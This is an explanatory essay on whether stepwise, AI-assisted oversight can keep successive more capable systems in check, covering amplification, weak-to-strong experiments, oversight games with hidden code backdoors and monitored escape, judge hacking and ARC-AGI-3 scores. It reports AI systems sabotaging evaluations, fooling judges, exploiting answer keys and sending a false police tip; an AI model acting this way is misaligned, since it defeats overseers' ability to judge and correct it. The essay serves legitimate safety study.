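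The person and the copies together should answer better than one copy alone, so developers train the system to give the team's answers directly. Copies of the improved system make a better team, and the developers train the system again on that team's answers. At the start the system answers at random, so the person can answer only questions easy enough to answer alone. The system learns those answers first, and the person can then split slightly harder questions.

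The scheme assumes that a person can always coordinate several copies of the system to do better than one. Christiano and colleagues point out that the team needn't be efficient, because the system still has something to learn even if ten copies do only 10 per cent better than one. They also note that the copies, unlike a team of people, have no careers or rivalries to manage.

The experiments used five small mathematical tasks, with a short program in place of the person. In one task, a table sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the system must find where a number ends up after many uses of the table. The program splits a question about 32 uses into two smaller ones: where the number ends up after 16 uses, and where that result ends up after 16 more. The system learnt all five tasks nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples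 of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that people can split up real questions about transport. Errors built up even in the small tasks. The team had to get several smaller answers right to get one larger answer right, so it was slightly less accurate at each new depth of question than the system was at the depth below. The finished system may also solve a problem in a completely different way from the way the person split it up.

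### The odds over ten steps

If people have a 95 per cent chance of judging each of ten new systems correctly, and their errors are independent, they have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of judging all ten correctly. If the chance for each system is 99 per cent, the chance for all ten is about 90 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of judging all ten correctly, they would need a chance of about 99.5 per cent for each.

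In this calculation, a single wrong approval ends the chain, which may be too pessimistic. A later judge might find the flaw, and developers could then return to an earlier system. But a wrongly approved system helps people judge its successor, and a misaligned one could sabotage that evaluation.

The result also depends on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that the method of judging has a blind spot, which would hide the same flaw at every step, and that nothing else can go wrong. The chain then holds with probability 0.95 instead of 0.60. But ten approvals in a row would be no evidence that the method works, because a method with the blind spot would also have approved all ten systems.

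Shared errors would make extra reviewers less useful, just as they would weaken Bowman's several checks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. Nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers measure substitutes for it, such as how honestly a model answers test questions. A mistaken belief about what a substitute shows can distort many results in the same direction without anyone noticing. The paper argues that this will happen more often when AI systems do the research than when people do.

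### When smaller steps help

If capability rises without large jumps, as DeepMind assumes, small steps are possible. Whether they are safer than large ones depends on how the risk of a wrong judgement grows with the gap between the judge and the new system.

Suppose that judging the whole climb in one step carries a risk of 10 per cent. If the risk grows with the square of the gap, a step half as large carries a quarter of the risk, or 2.5 per cent. Two such steps carry about 5 per cent in total, and n equal steps carry about 10/n per cent. The risk would grow this way if a judge could follow nearly everything a slightly better system did but quickly lost track of a much better one.

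If the risk is proportional to the gap between levels, dividing one step that carries a 10 per cent risk into ten equal steps would give each a risk of 1 per cent, and the total would still be about 10 per cent. This could happen if every new ability brought its own small chance of a hidden flaw, however many abilities arrived at once.

Some risk may also remain however small the step is, because testers can run the wrong version of a model or misread a result even when the new system is barely better than the old one. The last column of the table adds 0.2 per cent per step to the squared risk to account for this.

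| Number of steps | Risk grows with the square of the gap | Risk proportional to the gap | Squared risk plus 0.2% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 10% | 10.2% |

The figures are sums of the risks of each step, which slightly overstate the total risk. With the fixed minimum, seven steps carry the least risk, and fifty carry as much as a single leap. Nobody knows which column describes real AI systems, but some experiments give hints.

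### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained one copy of the large model on those labels, mistakes included, and another on the correct answers for comparison.

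The measure was the share of the gap between the small model's accuracy and that of a large model trained on correct answers that the large model recovered when trained on the small model's labels instead. If the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the large one reaches 90 per cent with correct answers and 75 per cent with the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers changed the loss to encourage it to keep its own confident answers. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, large models usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when teacher and student were fairly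 close in ability. Of the tasks tested, this one is the most like judging another AI system.

Burns and colleagues also tried using models of intermediate size. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on for three rounds. This helped considerably on chess puzzles, especially with the largest students, but only a little on the language questions and not at all on predicting preferences.

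In chess, a student recovered much less of the gap when its teacher was far weaker, so several short steps lost less than one long one. On the other tasks, the share recovered did not shrink as the gap widened, so there was little to gain from dividing the gap into shorter steps.

The experiment was easier than judging a superhuman system in at least one way, because GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could answer such questions. The weak teacher's labels only had to bring that knowledge out. No one has written text at a superhuman level on which to train a future model. Burns and colleagues could also measure success because they had the correct answers. When the gap was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learnt its teacher's mistakes. Stopping the training at the best moment would have required the correct answers, because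 the weak teacher's labels could not identify that moment.

### Success rates against the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. *Scalable oversight* means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. They had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to find the one killer hidden among the players. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a malfunction that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company.

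From the results, they estimated the chance of successful oversight when the strongest system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer, in ratings based on which models' answers people prefer. The estimates assume that the overseers climb in the best number of steps:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

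Even the figure for Debate is poor, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues found that success generally falls further as the gap widens.

More steps were not always better. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps. At high levels of ability, the model that hides the malfunction has an advantage even over an inspector of equal ability, so every extra step adds a risk that making the steps smaller cannot remove. If an inspector catches 90 per cent of the malfunctions hidden by a model of equal ability, the chance that ten tiny steps all succeed is about 35 per cent.

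The percentages should not be taken as forecasts. The researchers had told the models to deceive, the hidden malfunctions were often obvious to people, and escaping in a story is much easier than escaping from a computer. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. The finding that the results depend so much on the game is probably more reliable than any of the numbers, and it means developers can improve their chances by choosing a form of oversight that favours the overseer.

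### What researchers have added in 2026

Adding a critic may be one way to give the overseer an advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares two arrangements on code and logic problems. In the first, a strong model argues for its answer to a weaker judge. In the second, called debate, another strong model criticises that answer and the judge reads the whole exchange. The main result is that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models.

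However, a model trained to win a judge's approval can learn to get wrong answers accepted, even when the judge is more capable than the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them whenever an AI judge accepted an answer. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The judges accepted more answers over time, but the models' true accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of 12 settings. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. Better judges were harder to fool, though Wang could not separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and model.

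AI systems can also research how to supervise other AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a version of the 2023 problem, in which a very small model taught one eight times its size to choose the better of two chat answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent within five days, for about $18,000.

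Systems at one level greatly improved a method for supervising the next, but two facts weaken this apparently strong support for the chain. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents could also have their work scored, as often as they liked, by a computer that held the correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, they discovered that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. Superhuman work is hard to judge because the judge would have no such answer key.

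Developers don't seem to depend on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no research on how people themselves could oversee very large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

### How wide is the human range?

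Even a good method of judging takes time to use, so each level has to last long enough for people to study it. According to one argument, AI will pass through the human level before anyone notices, because the least and most able people have almost identical brains and so must be very close together on any scale of possible minds.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could mend in an afternoon. Someone who has built her own first car and got it to two miles an hour can't turn it into a rocket car in an afternoon, because she doesn't have the design. Similarly, the most able people may be better-working copies of a design that everyone shares.

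Grace adds that harmful mutations would make people's abilities vary whether or not a better mind was easy to design. The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence about how long AI will take to cross the human range.

The time computers take to cross the range of human skill varies widely by task. In chess, they took about 49 years to go from a beginner's rating of around 800, in 1957, to 2902, above any human rating, in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). They gained about 43 points a year on average, or 400 points every nine years or so. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that crossing the range in Go took over thirty years. But programs that name the objects in photographs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, according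 to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that a level can now pass much faster. It describes small, turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. Players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels. The claim that people can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

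A model's score for each level it completes is based on the number of actions successful human players took divided by the number the model took. The designers square this ratio, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6 per cent.

The scores below are for the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The scores up to September come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and thezvi reported the two from November.

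| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

Squaring could make steady progress look sudden, but it probably doesn't explain most of this rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The designers had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. The models seem to have gone from not understanding most of the games to understanding them.

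A model's score also depends heavily on the software around it. When OpenAI's software preserved GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations, the model scored up to 99.9 per cent. With this software and the model's reasoning set to maximum, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of the levels. A regulator who tested the model only on the standard setup would have placed it well below the human level.

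ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, because the test's games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not. But a proposal to stop at a given level needs tests that show when a model has reached it, and scores on this test rose from almost zero to nearly full marks within the year it appeared.

OpenAI's released models went from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in 55 days, which is less than the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei has proposed. The company must have had the later model for some of those 55 days, so its staff had longer to study it than outsiders did.

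Time also limits how much it helps to divide progress into smaller steps. If AI developers took two years to get from one general level to another, ten steps would leave 73 days for each, and fifty would leave about 15. Anthropic took two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. With 73-day steps, it could have found that fault before approving the next model, but with 15-day steps it would have approved about four more models first, unless it had taken more than two years overall.
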